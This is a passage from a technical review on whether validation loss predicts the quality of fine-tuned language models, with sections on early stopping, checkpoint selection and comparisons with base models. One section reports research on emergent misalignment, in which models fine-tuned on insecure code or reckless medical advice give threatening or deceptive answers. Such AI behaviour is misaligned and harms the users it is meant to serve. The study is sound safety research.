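The most thorough test of premise 4 comes from O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. All three work for Baseten, which fine-tunes models for business customers, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on four customers' datasets (support, leasing, security and docs), using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They trained each model on 5,000 examples for one epoch. They tested 16 recipes, where a recipe is a fixed combination of base model, dataset and tuning method. Within each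 recipe they varied the learning rate and batch size, which produced 224 fine-tuned models in total.

Each model then answered 200 test prompts from its own task, and GPT-5.5 graded the answers by criteria the customer had helped write. The main criterion was following instructions for support and avoiding critical errors for leasing. O'Neill and colleagues also measured each model's loss on the reference answers to the same prompts.

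Lower loss correlated with higher judged quality for both models and both tuning methods. With the four datasets pooled, the Spearman correlation was −0.88 for Qwen3-8B with LoRA and −0.38 for Qwen3-8B with full fine-tuning, and the two Llama correlations were in between. If losses and scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of −0.88 means that the model with the lower loss also has the better score in about 85% of pairs. At −0.38, it does so in about 63% of pairs, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

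The correlation had the expected sign in 14 of the 16 recipes. The two exceptions both used full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B and had correlations of about +0.13. Each contained only eight models, with very similar losses. With so few models, chance produces correlations of around 0.38 in either direction, so these two recipes are not evidence against premise 4. Noise in the judged scores pulls every correlation toward zero, so the true relationship is probably somewhat stronger than measured.

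The datasets made this an unusually favourable test. A model drafted each reference answer, an evaluator graded it and explained its faults, and the model revised it until it passed. The evaluator used the same criteria that the judge later applied to the fine-tuned models. A model that gave more probability to the reference answers was therefore favouring answers that had already met the judge's criteria, so premises 2 and 3 were close to true by construction. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is not independent of the training data. Their result supports premise 4 where the references are good, but offers little reassurance about a dataset like Hosen's, where many of the references were wrong.

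The fine-tuned models also differed a lot in quality, which makes ranking easier because even a crude measure can rank a failed run below a good one. The 224 runs come from a sweep of 1,008 runs on nine models, with LoRA learning rates that covered a hundredfold range. At the highest rate, 38 runs did not improve on their base models' loss.

Choosing between two good runs is harder, and there is less evidence for using loss to do it. Raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 64 lowered the loss by 0.006 to 0.010 nats, and going on to 128 changed it by less than 0.001. O'Neill and colleagues recommend rank 64 on this basis, but they did not have the judge score any of those models. They also used loss to choose a learning rate, and recommend 0.001 for LoRA at every size from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Using this rate throughout raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning the rate separately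 for each model.

### Comparisons across families, methods and epochs

In several comparisons from the same experiments, loss predicted quality poorly. Before any fine-tuning, O'Neill and colleagues measured loss and judged quality for six Qwen3 models and three Llama models. Within each family, lower loss went with better scores on every task. When the families were pooled, the correlation between loss and score was only −0.35, because on some tasks Llama models had both lower loss and lower scores than Qwen models of similar size.

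Tokenizer differences don't seem to explain this. Llama's tokenizer splits the support answers into about 129 tokens on average and the leasing answers into 192, while Qwen's splits them into 167 and 219. Spreading the same total loss over fewer tokens raises the average, so the tokenizer should have made Llama's loss look worse on these two tasks. The Llama models were apparently better at predicting the reference text but worse at writing good answers themselves.

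Loss was also a doubtful guide for choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, though LoRA typically achieved 98% of the same improvement. In a separate experiment, LoRA's judged scores matched or beat those of full fine-tuning and were clearly higher on leasing. Because the experiments used different runs, these findings don't directly contradict each other, but a developer who relied on loss would have chosen full fine-tuning every time, probably without getting better answers.

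Comparing losses across datasets makes even less sense. The average docs answer is about 20 times as long as the average support answer, and the number of training tokens alone accounted for about 60% of the variation in final loss. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that even a very large Qwen3 model's loss would level off at about 0.07 nats on support and 0.35 on docs, so a loss of 0.2 would be poor on support but implausibly good on docs.

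In the separate experiment on the number of epochs, O'Neill and colleagues trained the two 8-billion-weight models and a smaller Qwen3 model for one, two, four or eight epochs on the same 5,000 examples. In every case, validation loss was lowest by about two epochs and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. Judged task scores held steady or rose through eight epochs, so the models with the worst losses were often as good at the task as any others. Growing overconfidence could produce this pattern.

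Some fine-tuned models became worse at following instructions. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that software can check, such as a length limit. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on support data, it scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half of the recipes, and using LoRA did not prevent this.

One pair of runs suggests that rising loss is an unreliable warning of this damage. Both runs trained Qwen3-8B on support for eight epochs. With a constant learning rate, the loss was 0.13 nats and the IFEval score was 0.15. With the gradually lowered rate that O'Neill and colleagues normally used, the loss was almost the same, at 0.14 nats, but the score was 0.39.

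Replacing repeated examples with new ones lowered validation loss in all 30 comparisons. Even with 10,000 or 15,000 examples, though, four epochs gave a higher loss than one or two. IFEval scores also fell between one and four epochs in ten of twelve cases, by 0.15 on average.

O'Neill and colleagues also scored each eight-epoch model on the three tasks it had not been trained on. Fine-tuning raised scores on the trained task by 0.32 to 0.66 for docs, support and security, and barely at all for leasing, where the base models already did well. It lowered scores on every other task by 0.05 to 0.44. Scores might have fallen less with fewer epochs, but a developer who needs one model for several tasks can't rely on a ranking by loss on one of them.

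### Predicting results after reinforcement learning

When developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, validation loss after fine-tuning has predicted the final model's correctness better than accuracy measured at the same point. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This stage is expensive, so developers want to know in advance which fine-tuned model will benefit most, and they would naturally choose the one with the highest accuracy.

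Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested that choice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct on worked mathematics solutions, varying the number of examples and epochs, and then trained each version with reinforcement learning. For each measure, the table gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual final accuracy, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. A perfect prediction scores 1.

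| Measure taken after fine-tuning | Llama3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is right. It did about as well as validation loss but takes far more compute, because the model has to generate all those answers.

Accuracy was a weaker guide because repeating the same examples for more epochs usually raised it while leaving the model less room to improve. Validation loss also rose, and the models with higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning. As in O'Neill's epoch experiment, loss worsened while current performance improved, but here loss was the more useful measure. Kang and colleagues suggest that overtraining limits how widely a model explores, which would matter because reinforcement learning can only reinforce a right answer that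 the model sometimes produces.

The correlations come from only 16 versions of Llama and 10 of Mistral. Kang and colleagues also trained a third model, Qwen3-4B, but left it out because its final results were fairly similar across different kinds of fine-tuning. The evidence covers only mathematics and one method of reinforcement learning.

Kang and colleagues did not use validation loss to compare models fine-tuned on different selections of data, such as the shortest or longest solutions. Each selection had its own validation split, so a lower loss could just mean that that split's text was easier to predict. Pass@64 doesn't have this problem, and it correlated with final results at 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for accuracy.

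### Average scores and single benchmarks

Evidence from pretraining suggests that loss tracks average performance better than performance on any one task. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, for example, reports a single curve for mean accuracy, which averages out differences between benchmarks.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested eight small models trained on the same text in different ways. All seven models with a lower loss than the standard one also had a higher mean accuracy. Calculated from their figures, the Spearman correlation between loss and accuracy is −0.59 for the mean of five benchmarks, −0.90 for ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and +0.36 for PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. The model with the highest loss had the second-best PIQA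 score. Much of this variation is probably noise, because there are only eight models and they score close to chance. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the individual benchmarks closely.

In a larger review of existing data, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) similarly found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. This figure overstates the problem for a developer who only wants to rank models, because a curved relationship can still put every model in the right order.

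### Two earlier counterexamples

Researchers had doubts about loss as a guide to performance before these studies. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues saved a translation model at many points in pretraining and fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same translations. They measured validation loss and BLEU, which scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation. BLEU only approximates correctness, but COMET, a score that doesn't rely on counting shared words, gave similar results.

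Validation loss always improved with more pretraining, but translation quality sometimes didn't. When the pretraining text was entirely English and the fine-tuning set for English-to-French translation was fairly small, BLEU rose at first and then fell. When half of the pretraining text was French, BLEU and loss improved together. On English-to-German translation, BLEU and loss agreed for every pretraining mixture, including text that was entirely French or Romanian, so a lack of French in pretraining may not fully explain the English-to-French result. Isik and colleagues don't explain why the two language pairs behaved differently.

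In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained two models of the same size on artificial sentences from a random grammar. The models had nearly equal loss, but differed in how well a simple classifier could use their internal features to identify parts of a sentence's structure.

| | Pretraining loss (nats) | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
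| Training designed to spoil the features | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |

The second model is artificial, since nobody would normally train a model to have worse features. But Liu and colleagues also found the effect without deliberately making a model worse. Accuracy on new tasks kept rising after the loss had stopped falling, and larger models beat smaller ones with almost the same loss by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points. All of these experiments used simplified text, where a model can come close to the lowest possible loss, which fine-tuned models rarely do on real text.

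Liu and colleagues traced the difference to flatness. In a flat solution, small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, and the flatter models learned new tasks better. O'Neill and colleagues tested this idea on their fine-tuned models. Among models trained with the same recipe, flatness ranked judged quality less well than loss did, but it was more useful for predicting how much general ability a model had kept. Across eight versions of Qwen3-8B trained with two optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes), flatter models scored higher on IFEval. The absolute correlation with IFEval score was 0.71 for flatness and 0.36 for loss. Eight models are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits Liu's, which also concerned abilities outside the training task.

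### Conditions for a reliable ranking

Huang and colleagues divide loss into a style part and a capability part, which helps explain why validation loss ranks fine-tuned models correctly in some cases and not in others. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Style part (nats) | Capability part (nats) | Total loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good learning rate | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mediocre learning rate | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
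| Poor learning rate | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Model from another family | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The first three models share a training recipe. A poor learning rate makes a model worse at learning everything in the dataset, so both parts of the loss rise together, and ranking the three by total loss gives the right order. The fourth model was already good at predicting this style of text, so it has the lowest total loss even though it is the worst at the task.

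The first condition is that the models should start from the same base model. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly loss can rank models that don't. For 18 reasoning models from six families, tested on six hard benchmarks, rankings by loss on ordinary web text had an average correlation of only 0.36 with rankings by accuracy, where 1 would be perfect. A weighted loss on expert solutions to the benchmark problems did no better, at 0.33. But a combination of other statistics from the same kind of solutions, such as how often a model's top choices included the expert's next token, reached 0.81. The models' predictions clearly contained useful information about their ability, but most of it disappeared in the average loss. Finding the right combination, though, required accuracy scores from other benchmarks.

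Shared training data may matter more than shared architecture. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pretraining data and the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design and tokenizer. This would explain why Llama and Qwen models, which were trained on different data, don't fall on one line. Training data can't be the full explanation, because Isik's English-only checkpoints learned from a single source of text and still broke the pattern on French. Liu's larger and smaller models, which also shared their data, are another exception.

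The models should also share the same fine-tuning data, tuning method and validation set. The validation set has to resemble the intended use, since Yandex's rankings by loss were limited by the quality of its validation data. A ranking on one task is weak evidence of how the models would rank on instruction-following or other tasks, which need separate tests.

Models compared by validation loss should have had a similar number of passes through the data. Once some of them have trained past the point of lowest loss, a direct test of the task is safer if the developer plans to use the model without further training, as O'Neill's results for eight-epoch models show. If reinforcement learning will follow, Kang's results support using validation loss.

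Finally, validation loss ranks models correctly only when their losses differ enough, and nobody has established a general threshold. A developer can check a particular recipe by measuring task correctness for ten models chosen from across its range of losses. With ten models, a Spearman correlation has to be about −0.65 or stronger to be significant at the 5% level. Detecting a relationship as weak as the one for Qwen3-8B with full fine-tuning would take nearly 30 models, so the developer would have to measure the correctness of most of the candidates.

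## Early stopping on a validation split

A single fine-tuning run also produces many models, because training software can save a checkpoint every few hundred steps. Early stopping uses validation loss to choose one of these checkpoints, so it relies on premise 4 within one run. The procedure has four steps.

1. Before training, set aside a validation split.
2. Every k training steps, compute the validation loss, and save a checkpoint if the loss is the lowest so far.
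3. Stop training when a set number of evaluations in a row, known as the patience, bring no improvement.
4. Go back to the saved checkpoint with the lowest loss.

Suppose k is 100, the patience is three, and the losses from step 100 to step 600 are 1.20, 1.05, 0.98, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.04. Training stops at step 600, and the developer keeps the checkpoint from step 300. A longer patience uses more compute but makes it less likely that a brief fluctuation will end the run.

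Early stopping protects against overfitting, where a model fits its training examples at the expense of others from the same source. On each pass through the data, the model gives more probability to the exact wording of the training answers and less to other reasonable wordings. Eventually this raises the loss on unseen answers while training loss keeps falling.

Validation loss does not reveal mistakes that the training and validation answers share. It also does not reveal worse performance on kinds of questions missing from the validation split, or forgotten abilities that no validation example requires.

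The base model is rarely a candidate for selection, because the first evaluation usually comes after k steps of training. A developer could include it by computing the loss at step 0, but its loss would nearly always be higher than the best checkpoint's, since it hasn't yet learned the format of the reference answers. Franklin's TinyLlama base model would have been rejected for this reason, although none of its fine-tuned versions beat it on a benchmark.

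The table gives an invented example with five checkpoints and a patience of two.

| | Base model | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (nats) | 1.60 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Right answers, validation split | 50% | 58% | 64% | 68% | 71% | 72% |
| Right answers, held-out task | 64% | 66% | 63% | 60% | 58% | 57% |

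Early stopping keeps checkpoint 3, which is too early for questions like those in the validation split, since checkpoint 5 gets four more of them right in every hundred. On the held-out task, stopping earlier would have been better, because checkpoint 1 gets six more right in every hundred and even the base model gets four more. Adding the base model to the candidates would not have changed the choice, because it has the highest validation loss.

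### Stopping too early

Stopping at the lowest validation loss can end fine-tuning too soon. In 2022, OpenAI reported an example from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It had fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers. Validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but further training improved human ratings of the answers. OpenAI therefore chose the final fine-tuned model with a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

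A year later, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. As training went on, perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples rose, even though the quality of the model's answers, as graded by ChatGPT, improved. They chose checkpoints by hand, between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts they had written.

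Part of that mismatch may have come from the validation data. All 2,000 held-out examples came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, which supplied only 400 of the 1,000 training examples. The test prompts came from Reddit and from the researchers. Perplexity might have been a better guide if the validation text had been more like the test prompts.

In *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) published enough figures to compare the final test results of checkpoints chosen by validation loss with those of checkpoints chosen by a judge model. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 4,000 examples written by GPT-4-Turbo and saved a checkpoint after each of 15 epochs. For each checkpoint, they measured loss on held-out examples from the same dataset and had a judge model compare its answers to 100 held-out prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's. The final test was AlpacaEval 2.0,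 which makes the same kind of comparison on 805 other prompts. The win rates below are corrected for answer length because judge models tend to favor long answers.

| Epoch | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss (nats) | 1.18 | 1.30 | 1.61 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| Win rate, 100 held-out prompts | 20.4% | 37.0% | 45.5% | 39.5% | 52.8% | 42.8% | 44.1% |
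| Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 16.5% | 28.2% | 29.7% | 28.8% | 29.8% | 28.1% | 30.8% |

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss gives epoch 2, which has a win rate of 16.5% on AlpacaEval. If the checkpoint is chosen by win rate on the held-out prompts instead, epoch 11 is selected and the AlpacaEval win rate rises to 29.77%, even though held-out loss had nearly doubled by then. Keeping the last checkpoint would have done slightly better than either rule.

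These three projects measured how much people or judge models liked the answers, not whether the answers were correct. The checkpoint that Kaur and colleagues chose got 36.5% of GSM8K's mathematics problems right, compared with 38.0% for the base model, a difference that chance could easily explain. So the extra epochs made the model much better at writing answers that a judge prefers, but there's no sign that they improved its mathematics.

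More recent evidence comes from agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. The measure is whether the agent completed the task, which is much closer to correctness. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports 11 fine-tuning runs with validation loss recorded throughout. In ten of them the loss was lowest after the first epoch, but in all 11 the checkpoint with the highest success rate came from the third epoch or later. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points (median 3.9). These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers measured the drop on the same questions they had used to find the best checkpoint.

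*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) tracked Llama-3.1-8B over 50 epochs of training on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Validation loss usually reached its minimum within a few epochs and then rose steadily. The task success rate could keep improving long after that minimum, both on easy tasks like those in the training data and on harder ones. But some late checkpoints did much worse than neighboring checkpoints, so keeping the last one without testing it is risky too.

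Growing overconfidence probably explains much of this pattern. Some extra confidence may even help when sampling answers at random, because the model will pick unlikely tokens less often. Long training can still do other harm, and in O'Neill and colleagues' epoch experiment it often worsened instruction-following.

### Stopping too late

When fine-tuning damages an ability that the validation split doesn't test, the loss can keep falling long after the best checkpoint for that ability. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a card game where the model must use the values of four cards, each exactly once, to write an arithmetic expression that equals 24. In the training data, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the out-of-distribution test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt explains the new rule.

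The researchers fully fine-tuned two models, LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B. LLaMA's accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined until the run ended at checkpoint 1,100. Loss on test examples with the original rule didn't rise during that time, so early stopping would have let the run continue. The figures below are from one of their runs on this game.

| Checkpoint | 100 | 300 | 500 | 700 | 900 | 1,200 |
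|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, original rule | 24.8% | 37.2% | 45.7% | 58.1% | 70.1% | 76.1% |
| Right answers, new rule | 16.2% | 16.2% | 10.7% | 10.3% | 5.1% | 4.7% |

Jin and colleagues call this out-of-distribution forgetting rather than overfitting, because the model kept improving on new examples of the game it had trained on. With 234 test problems, the fall from 16.2% to 4.7% is about four standard errors, so it's very unlikely to be noise. Another run, with Qwen, is less convincing. Its accuracy under the new rule fell from 19.7% to 12.8% over 1,500 checkpoints, but it fluctuated along the way, and the overall drop is only about two standard errors.

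The exact position of LLaMA's peak is uncertain for the same reason. The model got 17.5% right at checkpoint 140 and 16.2% at checkpoint 60, a difference of three problems.

LLaMA also got worse at tasks outside the card game. Between checkpoints 140 and 1,100, its score fell from 81% to 62% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and from 46% to 36% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its score on IFEval stayed at 27%.

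Computing the loss on examples with the new rule instead would have stopped the run too early. Loss on those examples began to rise by about checkpoint 50, but accuracy on them rose from 12.4% at that checkpoint to 17.5% at checkpoint 140. The gain is only 12 problems, so it could partly be chance, but Jin and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. An answer in this game first lists the value of each card and then gives the sum. The model increasingly gave a king the value 10 even when the prompt said 13, which raised the loss on both parts of the answer. But it was also getting better at arithmetic, so when it read the cards correctly, it was more likely to find a sum that worked. The first change raised the loss more than the second lowered it. Better validation data therefore fixes only part of the problem if the developer still chooses the checkpoint by loss.

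Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen-2.5 on mathematical solutions from Open-R1, a public project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. They tested the models on six benchmarks outside mathematics, including IFEval and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. For both sizes, the best checkpoint on these tests was checkpoint 0, the base model. After fine-tuning, the average score fell from 55.3% to 51.1% for the larger model and from 46.4% to 42.0% for the smaller one. A developer who starts evaluating only after a few hundred steps would miss the best checkpoint.

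Results on mathematics itself were mixed. The chance of getting at least one right answer in several attempts rose by nearly three percentage points for both models. The average score on a single attempt rose from 36.5% to 37.8% for the larger model and fell from 26.7% to 25.7% for the smaller one. Jin and colleagues don't report validation loss for these runs, so these results show the value of including the base model but not which checkpoint early stopping would have chosen.

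In these experiments, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning recovered some of the lost accuracy but generally did not beat the best earlier checkpoint. It also helped only from a limited range of starting points, which for LLaMA on the card game were checkpoints 420 to 1,200.

### Where early stopping has worked

Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *DON'T REPEAT YOURSELF*, used early stopping by validation loss and checked whether this selected a good checkpoint. They wanted to improve coverage, the chance that at least one of many attempts at a programming problem is right. Coverage is useful when software can test every attempt and keep one that passes. They had Qwen3-4B write five solutions to each problem, showing it its earlier solutions each time and asking for something different. To make the model produce varied solutions without being asked, they then fine-tuned it with LoRA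 on all five, including any incorrect ones, without showing it the earlier attempts.

They set aside 10% of the problems for validation, keeping all five solutions to a problem on the same side of the split. They trained for five epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. To check this choice, they measured pass@100+, which is coverage with 100 attempts and an extended set of tests.

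| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, validation loss (nats) | 0.409 | 0.389 | 0.444 |
| HumanEval+, pass@100+ | 95.7% | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| MBPP+, pass@100+ | 88.4% | 88.4% | 87.2% |

On HumanEval+, epoch 2 had both the lowest loss and the highest coverage. On MBPP+, the lowest loss came at epoch 1, which tied for the highest coverage. Setting aside 30% of the problems instead of 10% led to the same choices. These results favor early stopping, but the differences between epochs were tiny. On HumanEval+, which has 164 problems, the best and worst epochs were only about one problem apart. On MBPP+, epoch 2 beat epoch 3 by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.4.

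Early stopping also didn't ensure that the fine-tuned model was more likely than its base model to answer correctly in a single attempt. Coverage rose by 11 to 13 points on three benchmarks, but the pass rate for individual attempts fell on all three.

| | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that pass, base model | 75.7% | 66.5% | 35.7% |
| Single attempts that pass, fine-tuned | 73.5% | 64.8% | 29.3% |

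The drops on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are small enough to be noise, but the drop on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, is too large for that. Fithian and colleagues expected some drop of this kind, and their method makes sense for anyone who can test 100 attempts. Someone who needs the first answer to be right would be better off with the base model. Fithian and colleagues compared epochs only on coverage, so we can't tell from their comparison whether another checkpoint would have avoided the drop.

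Early stopping can also prevent harm outside the task if the developer uses a signal that detects that harm. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. In the best-known example, some models trained to write insecure code also give threatening or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming.

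Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with LoRA, most of them twice with different random seeds. For comparison, they trained a twin of each model on secure code. They had the models complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. If the insecure-code model scored significantly worse than its twin, they counted it as misaligned. Seven runs met this condition by the end of training.

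To find a safe stopping point for each of the seven runs, they worked backwards from the last checkpoint to the latest one with no significant gap between the twins. By then, the models had learned an average of 93% of the training task, which was writing insecure code. The figure was at least 90% in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before its completions began to get worse.

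The signal here was the gap in behavior between two models. Validation loss could hardly have replaced it, because the validation examples were also insecure code, and a model learning to write such code would normally get a lower loss. The method also takes more work than ordinary early stopping, since it requires a second model and hundreds of judged answers per checkpoint.

A checkpoint judged "safe" may still be misaligned. A real gap can be too small to reach significance, and searching several checkpoints for one that passes makes missing such a gap more likely. Misalignment may also be hidden. With adversarial prompts designed to draw out bad behavior, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure-code counterpart, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

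Early stopping failed when the training task was closer to the harm being tested. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models to give reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned on the sentence-completion test. On average, this happened after 39% of the learning, and no checkpoint kept 90% of task performance while avoiding misalignment. This makes sense because a model that has learned to endanger patients has already learned some of what the test measures, so no stopping rule can separate the two.

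### Choosing by generated answers

A developer can have each checkpoint answer a small set of questions and keep the one that gets the most right, instead of selecting by loss. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this rule and three alternatives: keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss, keeping the last checkpoint without any testing, and checkpoint agreement, which compares the answers of all the checkpoints with one another. Checkpoint agreement needs questions but no reference answers, so it would be useful when nobody can supply them. But if every checkpoint has learned the same mistake from the training data, their agreement makes the mistake look correct.

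Scoring each checkpoint's generated answers directly measures what the developer cares about, provided that the questions resemble the intended use and the scoring is sound. This takes more computation than measuring loss, because a model has to generate an answer one token at a time but can score all the tokens of a reference answer in one pass. The extra computation is often modest. Kaur and colleagues compared 15 checkpoints using 1,500 judged answers, just under twice as many as a single AlpacaEval test requires.

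Selecting a checkpoint on validation data takes computing time and good questions, and the questions can be harder to get. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that needs neither. It selects checkpoints using the rewards the model earned during training on the problems it was least certain about. In the paper's mathematics experiments, this matched or beat selection on validation data. However, the method is for reinforcement learning, and ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers doesn't produce rewards.

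Scores are also noisy when there are few questions. In Kaur's experiment, the win rate on the 100 held-out prompts went from 39.5% at epoch 10 to 52.8% at epoch 11 and back to 42.8% at epoch 12. On the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, the same three checkpoints were within two points of one another, so epoch 11's lead was almost certainly due to luck. Choosing epoch 11 did little harm, since every checkpoint from epoch 7 onwards had an AlpacaEval win rate between 28% and 31%.

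Noise does more damage to the developer's estimate of how good the chosen checkpoint is. The checkpoint with the highest score is usually one that had good luck, so its score tends to be too high. The size of this bias depends on the number of checkpoints n, the standard error SE of each score, and the correlation ρ between the errors in different checkpoints' scores:

expected overestimate ≈ mₙ × SE × √(1 − ρ)

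This assumes that all the checkpoints are equally good and the errors are roughly normal. The factor mₙ is the average of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The correlation ρ matters because the checkpoints answer the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises all their scores together. Wang's rule of thumb for paired differences implies that ρ is about 0.5. If every checkpoint would get 60% right in the long run, the winner's score is too high by roughly the following amounts.

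| | Best of 5 checkpoints | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions | 4.0 points | 5.3 points | 6.5 points |
| 400 questions | 2.0 points | 2.7 points | 3.2 points |

Checkpoints from one run may be more alike than most pairs of models, which would raise ρ and reduce the bias. The bias still matters when the developer compares the best checkpoint with the base model. Suppose the base model and ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60%. On a set of 100 questions, the highest-scoring checkpoint would score about 65% on average and the base model 60%, so fine-tuning would appear to have improved accuracy by about five points when it had no effect.

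The remedy is to use one set of questions to choose the checkpoint and a separate set to measure both that checkpoint and the base model. Testing fewer checkpoints on the first set, perhaps one per epoch, also reduces the bias and takes less compute. If the developer has only 500 suitable questions, using 100 to choose and 400 to measure is reasonable. A slightly wrong choice among similar checkpoints does little harm, but the developer needs the comparison with the base model to decide whether to use the fine-tuned model at all.

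## When a fine-tuned adapter does worse than its base model

After choosing a checkpoint, a developer still has to decide whether to use it instead of the base model. Choosing it for its lower validation loss relies on premise 5, which is weak because the base model has not been trained on the form of the reference answers.

### Why the base model starts with a high loss

Asked for 15% of 80, a base model might write "15% of 80 is 12." If the reference answer is "Result: 12", the base model has a high loss on it despite knowing the answer. The probability of the reference answer is a product of two factors:

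p(reference answer) = p(form) × p(right content | form)

Here, "form" means the wording and layout, and "content" means the number 12. The figures below are invented. They assume that the base model is equally accurate in its own words, and that the software samples answers, so the share of right answers equals the probability of the right content.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
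| Probability of the reference form | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the right content | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Loss from form (nats per answer) | 6.91 | 0.11 |
| Loss from content (nats per answer) | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Total loss (nats per answer) | 7.01 | 0.62 |
| Right answers | 90% | 60% |

Fine-tuning cut the loss by more than nine-tenths, but it also reduced the number of correct answers by a third. The fine-tuned model's loss would stay below the base model's until the probability it assigned to the correct content fell to 0.001. A developer can make the comparison fairer by putting a few examples of the reference format in the base model's prompt before computing its loss.

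Accuracy can also understate what a base model knows when the format is unfamiliar. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned seven models with rank-32 LoRA on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in Arabic dialects, each with a single digit from 1 to 4 as its reference answer. They tested every model before and after fine-tuning on the same 100 questions in each of six other languages, taking the most probable digit as the answer. The table gives totals across the six languages. A "broken" answer is one that the base model got right and the adapter got wrong, and a "fixed" answer is the reverse.

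| | Base model | With adapter | Broken (of 600) | Fixed (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3% | 78.8% | 30 | 231 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.5% | 80.5% | 22 | 154 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.2% | 90.5% | 4 | 18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 84.0% | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 72.8% | 74.2% | 17 | 25 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.0% | 76.8% | 19 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 75.2% | 7 | 7 |

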